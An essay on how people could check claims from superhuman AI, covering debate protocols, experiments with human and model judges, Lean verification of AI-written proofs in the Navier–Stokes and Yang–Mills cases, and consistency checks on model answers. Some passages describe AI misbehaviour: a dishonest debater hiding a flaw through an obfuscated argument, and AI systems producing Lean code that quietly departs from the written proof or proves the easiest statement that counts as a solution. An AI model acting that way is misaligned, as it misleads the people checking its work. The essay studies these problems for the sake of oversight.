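Few questions about medicine, law or software have the exact form that an interactive proof needs. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed using debate to get reliable answers to questions that depend partly on human judgement. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person who knows less than either decides which is right. The debaters can narrow the dispute each round. If they divide the disputed part of an argument into ten pieces and keep one, six rounds reduce a million steps to one for the person to judge.

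*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One system writes a long piece of code, and another claims that a certain function returns the wrong value. The first system traces through the function to defend it. The second replies that one step relies on a library that behaves differently in the version the company uses. The human judge can look up the version number and settle the dispute without reading the rest of the code.

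This works only if the honest debater can find the bad step. Irving and colleagues had assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always find it. In 2020 Beth Barnes described what is now called the obfuscated-argument problem, which arises without that assumption.

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. The debater divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and asserts that none of the ranges contains a factor. Its opponent can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime without revealing any factors. The opponent then knows that at least one assertion is false, but can't tell which without factoring the number. If it challenges the wrong range, the judge finds nothing wrong there and the false claim survives. The dishonest debater can make this argument without knowing where the flaw is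 either.

In this example, a judge who knew the quick test could run it, but most long arguments have no such shortcut. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscated arguments had already arisen naturally in the work Barnes reported.

### Betting on where the flaw is

Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond with a method that doesn't require the critic to find the flaw. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones, and another, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a claim whose estimate it considers wrong and must say whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach something a person can judge. The prover earns a reward in proportion to the estimator's errors.

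Suppose a bad argument rests on ten smaller claims. Exactly one is false, but neither the prover nor the estimator can identify it, so the estimator gives each claim a 90 percent chance of being true. Whichever claim the prover picks will probably be true. The estimator's figure is then off by only 10 percentage points, and the prover gains little from a flaw it can't find.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any dishonest prover, there is an estimator with comparable computing power that wins on average. An honest prover can also win, but only if it knows the answers to its smaller claims and its argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if its conclusion is never more than ρ times as likely to be wrong as its least reliable smaller claim. Suppose the conclusion is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. Overturning it would take errors in a sixth of all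 the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones, so ρ is 4. In a chain of 100 steps that must all be correct, a single error is enough to overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 100.

If a true claim has only unstable arguments, the method rejects it. It therefore leans towards false rejection, and works better for evidence that accumulates than for long chains of deduction. An earlier preprint had an error in the main theorem because of how it defined stability, and three of the co-authors found and fixed it.

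*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the probabilities with a simpler rule, under which the challenger may either show that the argument is too unstable, which wins the debate, or pick one of the smaller claims at random and dispute it. Suppose the defender says that two thirds of the papers on a subject are sound and support its conclusion, when fewer than half are. Then at least a quarter of the papers it cites must be bad, and ten random picks will find one about 94 percent of the time. If the defender instead says that 50 papers out of 99 support it, a single bad paper among the 50 could reverse the verdict, and the challenger would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it.

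The saving grows when each paper rests on further evidence. With 99 items at each of three levels, a person who checked everything would have to judge 970,299 items. If ρ is 4 at every level, a random path to the bottom has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false item, so about 190 debates are enough to catch a false claim 95 percent of the time. In this version, honesty is each side's best strategy on every question, whatever the other side does. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, using people's verdicts but no information about how they reach them.

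All these guarantees assume that people judge the final small claim correctly. Debate could therefore validate a conclusion that nobody can grasp as a whole, if it breaks down into pieces that somebody can. But if a claim depends on a concept that no human can form, some of the pieces will probably depend on it too, and a human verdict on those would be worthless.

### Does debate help real judges?

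*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on 507 people. The topics were real but little-known developments in science and technology, such as "mirror life". Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Carro and colleagues balanced the groups so that about half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic.

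In a study by Carro and colleagues, people's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after they read a debate between copies of a model. That is still not far above the 50 percent that guessing would give. In a comparison group, a single copy argued for one answer, which was not always the true one, and accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change within the range of chance. When the researchers pooled several people's answers after debate and weighted them by confidence, accuracy reached 65.3 percent. They also asked some participants about a related question instead of the one debated, and found no significant improvement.

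Language models did less well as judges. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that just missed statistical significance. Most of the other models hardly changed.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for mixed results like these. The researchers paired stronger models with weaker judges on programming problems and visual puzzles whose correct answers they could check. One model proposed an answer and another criticised it, and both could say what they actually thought. Adding the critic significantly improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five pairings, mostly because the judge approved fewer wrong answers, but made no difference in the other two.

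In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Neither was true in the pairings that failed. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but the pattern makes sense, because a critic who says "this program fails when the input is zero" gives the judge something to test. Elasky and colleagues also found that further rounds of rebuttal added almost nothing to the benefit of one independent critique, which counts slightly against the idea that debaters must narrow a dispute step by step.

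In both experiments, the researchers knew the right answers, and human experts could settle the questions. Neither experiment tested a debater whose best arguments are beyond all human experts.

### Is there a general test for superintelligence?

People could examine the machine itself instead of its claims. In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary machine is superintelligent. Their argument builds on Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will finish or run forever.

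Suppose a tester program could read any program and correctly report whether it was superintelligent. Someone could then combine a program S, known to be superintelligent, with any other program P, so that the combination runs P first and behaves exactly like S if P ever finishes. If P runs forever, the combination never does anything. Testing the combination would therefore show whether P finishes. No program can determine that for every P, so the tester can't exist. Rice's theorem extends this argument to every trait that depends only on what a program computes and that some programs have and others lack.

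Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes the conclusion. He argues that Rice's theorem can't in general settle whether a trait such as intelligence is decidable, so deciding whether a machine has it may be possible. In the example above, the combined program would count as superintelligent even if P took a billion years to finish, which seems odd because the program would answer nothing until then. If superintelligence requires reasonably fast answers, it depends on more than what the program eventually computes, and Rice's theorem doesn't apply directly. For example, people can decide whether a program solves 90 of a given 100 problems within an hour each by running it.

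Even if Alfonseca and colleagues are right, their result rules out only a procedure that works for every possible program. A program that prints "hello" and stops will clearly finish, and engineers often prove useful facts about particular programs. People facing a real machine would have one program to assess, and could insist on a design that makes it easier to analyse. Fox also points out that certainty would take a mathematical proof, which is an extremely high standard. Undecidability has little bearing on Bailey's question, which was whether people could get any good evidence at all.

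### Claims with no rule for a correct step

Every method for checking claims needs a small step that people can judge. To check factors, they multiply them, and to check the sum, they do a calculation with one pair of numbers. A formal proof, such as those that AI systems wrote in Lean in 2026, needs rules of inference that everyone accepts. *Universal Semantic Communication II* (Juba and Sudan, 2009) states, as the general condition, that communication without a common language is feasible if the parties' goals are "verifiable and compatible".

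Some claims don't meet that condition. Suppose a machine argues that it is wrong to breed animals for food even if they live happily. Breaking the argument up soon leads to smaller questions, such as whether a creature can benefit from coming into existence. Philosophers who disagree about the conclusion also disagree about these, and no calculation or experiment would settle them in a way both sides would accept. A verifier could still catch contradictions and factual errors, but an argument can be free of both and still be wrong. A superior mind's argument might also use steps that no human philosopher has considered.

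Debate doesn't remove the difficulty. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), researchers had language models debate questions for which neither the judge nor the debaters had a correct answer. The models were more persuasive when they defended positions that matched their prior beliefs, but in direct comparisons, their arguments against those beliefs received higher ratings for quality, especially for clarity and relevance. Without an answer key, the researchers couldn't find out whether persuasiveness or quality was the better guide to the truth, and a judge has no independent way to choose between them when they conflict.

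## What happened when AI produced proofs that mathematicians could not read?

Mathematicians, unlike philosophers arguing about animals, have an exact rule for deciding whether each step of an argument is correct. In September 2026, that rule led them to accept an AI system's proof that hardly any of them could follow.

The proof is about the Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers and weather forecasters use to calculate how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density, the equations are

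∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f and ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (how strongly the fluid resists flowing), and f is any outside force, such as gravity. Nobody knew whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth or can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite somewhere within a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered a million dollars for an answer.

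On 8 September OpenAI announced that blow-up can happen. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how an unreleased model found the proof. The company ran many copies of the model as agents that could run code and message one another. In the group that succeeded, about 10,000 agents worked at once and finished after 88 hours, using about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models write in. A second model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours turning the result into a formal proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics.

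The agents' solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches until it is long and thin. It speeds up without limit, but its total energy stays finite. An outside force drives it, and keeping that force smooth is the delicate part. Anyone can choose a flow that becomes infinite, put it into the equations and work out what force would produce it, but usually that force becomes infinite too, which the problem forbids. To avoid this, the terms that describe the flow have to cancel one another almost completely even as they grow without limit. The much simpler equation x′ = x² + f shows the difference. If x = 1/(1 − t), x becomes infinite at t = 1, but x′ and x² both equal 1/(1 − t)², so they cancel and f = 0. If x = 1/(1 − t)², they don't cancel, and f becomes infinite as well.

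*OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* (Stan, 2026) reported on the evening of the announcement that OpenAI had only described its result on a call with journalists. Other people could check the claim once the company released a 166-page paper and the Lean code. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University who uses AI in his own research, told NPR (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026) that the paper "is not written for humans" and doesn't explain which parts matter and which are routine. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Yet within two weeks NPR found few mathematicians who thought the proof was wrong. Gómez-Serrano said the Lean code had compiled, and on this basis the community seemed to agree that the proof was correct.

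### What Lean checks

A Lean file states a theorem and then gives instructions for proving it. An instruction can be as brief as the single word "ring", which directs Lean to prove an equation by ordinary algebra. Lean expands each instruction into a complete chain of elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed list of rules. If one step fails, the file does not compile. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the instructions or why, so a theorem that compiles is equally secure whether its proof came from a professor, a machine or random typing.

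People still have to trust a few things. A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through, but the kernel is short enough for experts to examine, and programmers have written independent versions that can recheck a proof. An author could also cheat by adding the conclusion as an axiom, or by using the keyword "sorry", which tells Lean to accept a step without proof. Anyone can search for signs of either.

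The largest risk is that the formal theorem doesn't mean what people think it means. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. There is no such n, because x = n and y = 0 always solve the equation, so r is undefined. Lean accepts a translation of the remark anyway. In Lean's mathematical library, the smallest member of an empty set of natural numbers is 0 by convention, so the code sets n to 0 and r to 1, and the identity holds for r = 1.

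Mistakes of this kind have already appeared in a large project. In spring 2026, Meta claimed to have used AI to translate 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean community, who looked at one book in which Meta claimed to have formalised 56 percent of the target statements. He could not find a formalised statement without a fatal error. All the code that Meta counted had compiled, and other AI systems had checked whether the translations matched the originals.

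A person therefore has to read the formal statement and every definition it uses, and confirm that they express the intended theorem. How much work this takes depends on the theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, and its Lean statement is about as short. The formal proof by the AI company Anthropic is 13 million lines long, but nobody has to read those lines to know what they prove. A theorem about fluids needs longer definitions, such as what counts as a smooth flow with finite energy. Even so, the part that people must read is tiny compared with what the kernel checks.

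### A paper that doesn't match its proof

The 166-page paper may be wrong even if the Lean code compiles. Bastounis and colleagues show this, starting with a theorem small enough to check by hand, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, a wrong proof that factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claimed that neither factor is ever negative in this range. The correct factors are (x + 1)(x − 1)². At x = 0 the expression equals 1, but the wrong factoring gives −1. When they asked for the argument as a Lean proof that compiles, ChatGPT corrected the factors and returned a valid proof. Anyone who treated the successful compilation as a check on the original argument would have accepted a wrong proof.

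Something similar happened in the Navier–Stokes case. Lemma 8.6 of OpenAI's paper concerns a smooth function F that repeats in two directions, like a wallpaper pattern. An operation N takes the rate of change of F along one fixed slanting direction, and N⁻¹ undoes it. If ‖F‖ₘ stands for the largest size that F and its derivatives up to the m-th order reach, the paper claims that

‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Cₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₄,

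where Cₘ is a constant. The corresponding Lean code proves this only with m + 5 on the right. It needs control of five extra derivatives of F where the paper claims that four are enough, so it proves a weaker statement.

The difference comes from how the two proofs handle F as a sum of waves. Undoing N can enlarge a wave of frequency k by a factor of about 1 + |k|, while each extra derivative that the proof controls shrinks the bound on that wave by the same factor. Four extra derivatives therefore leave a bound of about 1/(1 + |k|)³. The number of waves with frequency near r grows in proportion to r, so the total behaves like 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which is finite. The Lean proof uses a less efficient argument that needs a fifth derivative. The paper's lemma may well be true, but the Lean code doesn't prove it.

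Bastounis and colleagues found a larger mismatch in a later bound on the fluid's pressure. The paper states the bound in terms of one measure of the flow's speed. The Lean version also includes a measure of how sharply the velocity changes from place to place, and the paper's bound does not follow from the Lean version. The proofs also differ, because the paper cites a textbook theorem and the Lean proof uses a simpler one instead.

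They attribute these mismatches to how AI systems translate proofs. The system uses the written argument as a guide, writes some Lean code, tests whether it compiles, and revises it until it does. The test checks only whether the code proves the final theorem. If the written argument contains an error, code that copies the error won't pass, so the system has to find another way to prove the theorem. The finished code is therefore useful for checking whether the theorem is true, but it is poor evidence that the paper's argument is correct.

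Bastounis and colleagues state that they make no claim about whether the paper's proof is correct. Two mismatched bounds in 166 pages do not show that it contains an error. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. That explanation is reasonable, but it would confirm the main point, that Lean has checked only one of them.

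### How hard is faithful translation?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a general theorem about translation, which they summarise by saying that faithful translation by AI is "harder than any computational problem". The theorem generalises the example of the number n that doesn't exist. Given a polynomial equation in n and at least nine other unknowns, the question is whether some value of n leaves it without any solution in natural numbers. They prove that no algorithm can answer this for every such equation, even with an oracle that correctly determines whether any given program will eventually stop.

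The question is so hard because it nests one infinite search inside another. Finding out whether a program stops only requires searching for one step at which it does. This question requires searching for an n and then showing that all of the infinitely many candidate solutions fail for that n. The researchers nest further searches to construct harder versions, with no limit on how hard they can get. A translator that always either produced a faithful translation or correctly reported that none was possible would have to answer all of these questions.

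The theorem matters little in practice. It rules out a perfect automatic translator, one that must give a correct verdict on every possible text, but human mathematicians could not meet that standard either. It doesn't apply to a translator that may say "I can't tell whether this number exists", or to one that requires authors to prove that a number exists before they use it, as good mathematicians already do. The examples from Meta's textbooks and OpenAI's paper are much better evidence about how often real translations go wrong.

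### The theorem, the argument and the problem

Lean gives very strong evidence that the formal theorem is true. Anders Hansen, who wrote the critique with Bastounis and Circelli, told the Hindustan Times that he thinks the code accurately reflects a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. People will have to read the written argument to find out whether it is also right. Whether the theorem answers the question that mathematicians had in mind is a separate issue.

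The official description of the problem offers four statements, and proving any one of them counts as a solution. A says that a flow with no outside force always stays smooth in unlimited space, and B says the same for a repeating box. C and D say that, in the same two settings, a flow can break down when a smooth force acts on it. OpenAI proved C and D. A and C could both be true, because A only covers flows with no outside force.

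Most specialists cared about flows without an outside force. *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (Howlett, 2026) reports that three mathematicians posted a proof in mid-September that the blow-up disappears when the force does, so OpenAI's method can't be extended to the unforced case. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago concluded that the Clay problem is settled but the most important problem is still open. Diego Córdoba, who developed the forcing method with Luis Martínez-Zoroa, pointed out that some outside force acts on every fluid we know of. But the force in OpenAI's proof is an elaborate construction unlike anything in nature, and the question was interesting because people wanted to know whether a fluid could break down by itself.

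The kernel could not have detected any of this. A program that searches for the easiest statement that counts as a solution will find a loophole if there is one, much as the detector-design program did when Krenn's team scored it at too few frequencies. In this case, people understood the subject well enough to see within two weeks what had happened. TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* explains that a solution must appear in an approved publication and survive at least two years of scrutiny before the Clay Institute will consider awarding a prize. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

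The Navier–Stokes case is the clearest counterexample so far to Bailey's statement that people must understand a claim before they can validate it. Mathematicians validated the theorem and are still trying to understand the proof, though they did need to understand what the theorem states. The proof is also weak knowledge, in Bailey's sense, because humans had invented the forcing method and were close to a solution themselves.

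### Hundreds of manuscripts with less checking

A month later, on 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. This release was much larger than the previous one and had much less evidence behind it. About 42 percent of the main results had a Lean proof by late November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors.

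Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts one day after their release. One contained a sign error that invalidated its central argument, and the other two used a construction that depended on that argument. The company also revised fourteen others, repairing proofs and correcting claims. Reports differ about who found the error in the withdrawn manuscripts. OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while *Scientific American* credited outside experts.

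Within about a day, someone had found a serious fault in 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4 percent. That share is a poor guide to how many faults remain. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs that Lean hasn't checked to contain errors, possibly grave ones. He wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* puts the total at roughly 4,000 problems, from which the company selected the results it judged significant.

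The failures matter because a model that tries many problems has many chances to produce a convincing mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it really solved 300 of the 4,000 problems and wrote a plausible but wrong proof for 2 percent of the other 3,700. Of its 374 apparent solutions, 74, or about a fifth, would be wrong. If it had tried only 400 problems and solved the same 300, the same 2 percent would add just two wrong proofs. Someone who sees only the apparent solutions can't tell these situations apart. Formal proofs avoid this because a wrong proof won't compile, however many problems the model has tried.

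Mathematicians had to read the papers that had no formal proofs to check them. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and a leading user of Lean, looked through thirty manuscripts close to his field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a formal proof. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hardy's first reaction to Ramanujan's letter was similar. Melissa Lee of Monash University said that a colleague could not understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems. Any paper without a formal proof could be a real advance or a mistake, and specialists would need weeks or months to find out which. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought that OpenAI should have announced the formally verified papers first.

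OpenAI added more results on 26 October. The most surprising was a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, roughly the claim that for certain problems no algorithm can do fundamentally better than an exhaustive search. Most computer scientists believed the hypothesis, and hundreds of papers assume it. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that the company published the disproof and recruited experts, including the scientists who proposed the hypothesis, to examine and explain it. When a proof is hard to read, it is reasonable to suspect it because experts disbelieve the result, but a formal proof of a correct statement would outweigh their disbelief.

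### A proof that a committee would not release

Another result that OpenAI announced on 26 October tested how far a formal proof can replace a readable one. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe the forces between elementary particles, and its predictions match experiments extremely well. But nobody had shown that the theory makes sense as exact mathematics in four dimensions. Solving the Millennium Prize Problem requires proving that it does, and also that it has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI claimed to have proved the first part.

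OpenAI withheld the 1,147-page written proof and gave the material to a committee of five physicists led by David Gross. The committee wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it. The independent mathematicians who advise OpenAI on releases called for immediate publication, according to *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), a post by Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University who has long criticised exaggerated claims in physics.

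On 10 November the committee declared itself satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the physicists had compared the formal theorem, which came with about a million lines of Lean, with the problem it was supposed to solve. They concentrated on this comparison, which Lean's kernel can't make, and said they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof. Later in November, under pressure from critics, they also released it.

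In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Woit doesn't dispute that the theorem is true but argues that it isn't the one the prize requires. The official description, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, excludes proofs of "weak existence" by compactness unless they also establish further properties of the theory. The sequence 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on shows why this matters. Its terms stay within fixed limits, so a general theorem guarantees that some selection of them converges, or settles down to a single value. But picking every other term gives 1 or −1, depending on where one starts, and the whole sequence doesn't converge. Physicists approximate Yang–Mills theory by simpler theories, and a compactness argument similarly shows that some selection of these approximations converges. It doesn't show that every selection leads to the same theory, or that the result behaves as Yang–Mills theory should.

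If Woit has described the result correctly, OpenAI's claim to have solved part of the prize problem is misleading, even though the Lean proof is sound. His posts are hostile, but he quotes the sentence he relies on, so anyone can compare it with the theorem. On the other side, Jaffe, who helped to write that sentence, sits on the committee, and Witten told Mint that the result was a very important milestone. They may value it as a step towards the theory without thinking it meets the terms of the prize.

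OpenAI had also claimed a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the theory that covers all the known particles. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit replies that the construction has nothing to do with the Standard Model because it has no Higgs field, which gives particles their masses in that theory. He adds that the committee's assessments of this material are highly incomplete. Lean can't help resolve this disagreement, because the claim about the Standard Model appears in the announcement and not in the theorem.

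### A dispute without a formal proof

Mathematicians had faced an unreadable proof before, written by a human without Lean. In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted about 500 pages that he said proved the abc conjecture, which concerns whole numbers with a + b = c that share no common factor. If R is the product of the primes that divide a, b or c, counting each prime once, then c is usually smaller than R. But in 3 + 125 = 128, the only primes are 2, 3 and 5, so R is 30 and c is much larger. The conjecture says that such cases are rare. For any exponent above 1, such as 1.01, only finitely many triples have c greater than R raised to that exponent.

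Mochizuki was a respected number theorist, but he had built the proof in a theory of his own with an unfamiliar vocabulary, and few people could follow it. In March 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two German mathematicians, spent a week with him in Kyoto. They concluded that Corollary 3.12 of the third paper had a gap that no small change could repair. Mochizuki answered that they had oversimplified his theory by treating several copies of an object as identical when the theory has to keep them distinct. His own institute's journal published the papers in 2021. He remained convinced of the proof, but most number theorists outside his circle did not accept it. By 2025, thirteen years into the dispute, nobody had produced a formal proof that could end it, though Mochizuki had expressed interest in using Lean.

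The experts on both sides in Kyoto had studied the same step and could not agree whether it was valid. A Lean version would force someone to write down exactly what the copies are and when they count as the same. If Lean's kernel then accepted the corollary, that would settle the matter in Mochizuki's favour, provided that people agreed on the definitions. A failure would settle much less, because a proof can fail to compile when the translator has misunderstood it or left something out. Lean is therefore much better at preventing people from accepting a wrong proof than from rejecting a correct one.

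An AI system might one day read Mochizuki's papers and produce a Lean proof of the abc conjecture. Mathematicians would then know that the conjecture was true, but, as the case of the wrongly factored polynomial shows, they would not know whether Mochizuki had proved it. The system might have repaired his argument or replaced it with a different one.

A computer cannot check most important claims this way. HeadTopics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* quotes several South African researchers who compare Yang–Mills theory with quantum gravity, the unfinished attempt to reconcile gravity with quantum physics. For Yang–Mills, the theory was known, a strategy existed, and a computer could check the answer line by line. In quantum gravity, physicists have not agreed on what needs to be proved. If a machine announced a solution, Lean could check whether its conclusions followed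 from its assumptions, but the assumptions themselves would be in doubt.

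## Can agreement among answers replace an outside check?

When people can't check a claim step by step or wait for its results, they can still ask more questions and compare the answers, as detectives do when they question witnesses separately. Witnesses who saw the same event usually agree about details they had no reason to rehearse, while people inventing a story tend to contradict one another. If the same is true of machines, answers based on knowledge should be consistent when people repeat a question, reword it, ask related questions or consult another machine, while invented answers should conflict.

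Even if humans can't perceive any consistency in strong knowledge, as Bailey suspected, they can still notice that a machine has given two answers that can't both be right.

### Asking the same question ten times

Language models pick each word partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently each time. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses this variation to detect "confabulations", answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. In one example, a model asked to name the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right answer, the mutant protein KRAS G12C, and sometimes gives KRAS G12D.

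They have the model answer the question ten times. A second language model then sorts the answers by meaning, putting two in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. Finally they calculate the "semantic entropy". In its simplest version this is Shannon's formula, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, with pᵢ as the share of the answers in the i-th group. Some invented results for the sotorasib question show how the score behaves:

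| Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All ten give G12C | 0 |
| Seven give G12C, two give G12D, one gives another protein | 0.80 |
| Each gives a different protein | 2.30 |
| All ten give G12D | 0 |

In the second row, the three groups contribute 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23. The last row shows the main weakness, that a consistently wrong model gets the same perfect score as a consistently right one.

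Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Given a random correct answer and a random wrong one, the score ranked the correct one as more reliable 79 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for a version based on wording alone and 50 percent for guessing. The method sometimes grouped answers incorrectly. For a question about when a television service was launched, it put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different groups and flagged a correct answer as a likely confabulation.

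*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a way to estimate the score with much less computation, and *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) argues that small changes to a model can shift the probabilities the score is based on. Even an efficient and stable estimate can't detect an error that the model makes every time. Farquhar acknowledged this when the University of Oxford (2024) announced the original work, and added that the most dangerous failures happen when a model is confidently and systematically wrong.

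Repeated sampling therefore reduces false acceptance, but only of nonsense that varies between samples. It can also cause false rejection, since ten requests for a bridge design may produce ten different bridges that would all stand up. Sorting answers by meaning is another problem for Bailey's case, because a person or program has to recognise when two answers mean the same thing. If neither people nor their sorting program understood an insight, ten statements of it might look like ten unrelated claims.

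### Questions whose answers must fit together

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) compares answers to different questions. If a forecaster gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50 percent chance of surviving the group stage, because no team can win the tournament without surviving that stage. If it gives only 40 percent for the group stage, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong. People who can't forecast football can still recognize the error, but they can't tell which forecast is wrong.

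Fluri and colleagues applied the idea to Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human. Few people could say whether Leela has judged a difficult position correctly. But even a beginner knows that White's chances in one position must equal Black's in the mirror image, where the two sides have exchanged places. Turning the board also makes no difference if there are no pawns and neither side can castle. Leela gives each position a value from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), and the researchers counted how often two values that should match did not:

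| Change to the position | Positions tested | Values differ by more than 0.05 | Values differ by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Play the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |

In one position from a master-level game, the chess engine Leela put Black's chance of winning at 68 percent and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at zero, because White could now threaten mate. Fluri and colleagues used a program to search for rotated boards that would expose contradictions, and found up to nine times as many contradictions as by random search.

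Leela still beats every human player despite these failures, so anyone who stopped trusting it after the first contradiction would lose excellent advice. An inconsistency proves that at least one of the conflicting judgements is wrong, but it is weak evidence that any other judgement is wrong.

It therefore helps to measure how bad an inconsistency is, for example by imagining bets against the forecaster. Suppose it gives a 60 percent chance of rain tomorrow and a 50 percent chance of no rain. The forecaster should then pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 50 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't. Someone who sells it both tickets collects $1.10 and pays out $1, whether or not it rains.

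*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) scores forecasts by the largest profit that a trader could guarantee by exploiting their inconsistencies. In *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), the model GPT-OSS-120B answered 14 questions for each of 100 combinations of a stock and a date. A trader could have made at least 0.1 percent of the stake on 48 of the combinations, but at least 1 percent on only six. These small inconsistencies are compatible with the finding in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) that most models already handle simple relations between forecasts correctly, such as when outcomes exclude one another.

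Inconsistency is a useful warning only if inconsistent answers also tend to be less accurate. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested this on seven recent models, using problems whose exact answers he could calculate. He asked for a probability directly, then asked in separate conversations for the probabilities needed to calculate it. For example, suppose a model estimates a 70 percent chance that a news source is careful, and that the source's report is 90 percent likely to be true if the source is careful and 40 percent likely if it is careless. The report should then have a 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 75 percent chance of being true. If the model answers 60 percent when asked directly, its answers are inconsistent.

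The two most consistent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, missed their own totals by less than two percentage points on average. In every model, errors were 2.2 to 4.8 times as large for badly inconsistent answers as for consistent ones. Part of this difference is automatic, since two numbers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. The two best models gave only six badly inconsistent answers between them, so their figures are uncertain. Even the consistent answers had average errors equivalent to about 5 to 10 percentage points for probabilities near 50 percent.

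Potash also asked some questions in three wordings. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were equally inconsistent on average, but most of GLM's inconsistency changed with the wording, so averaging several answers could reduce it. Much of Gemini's stayed the same across wordings, so averaging would not remove it.

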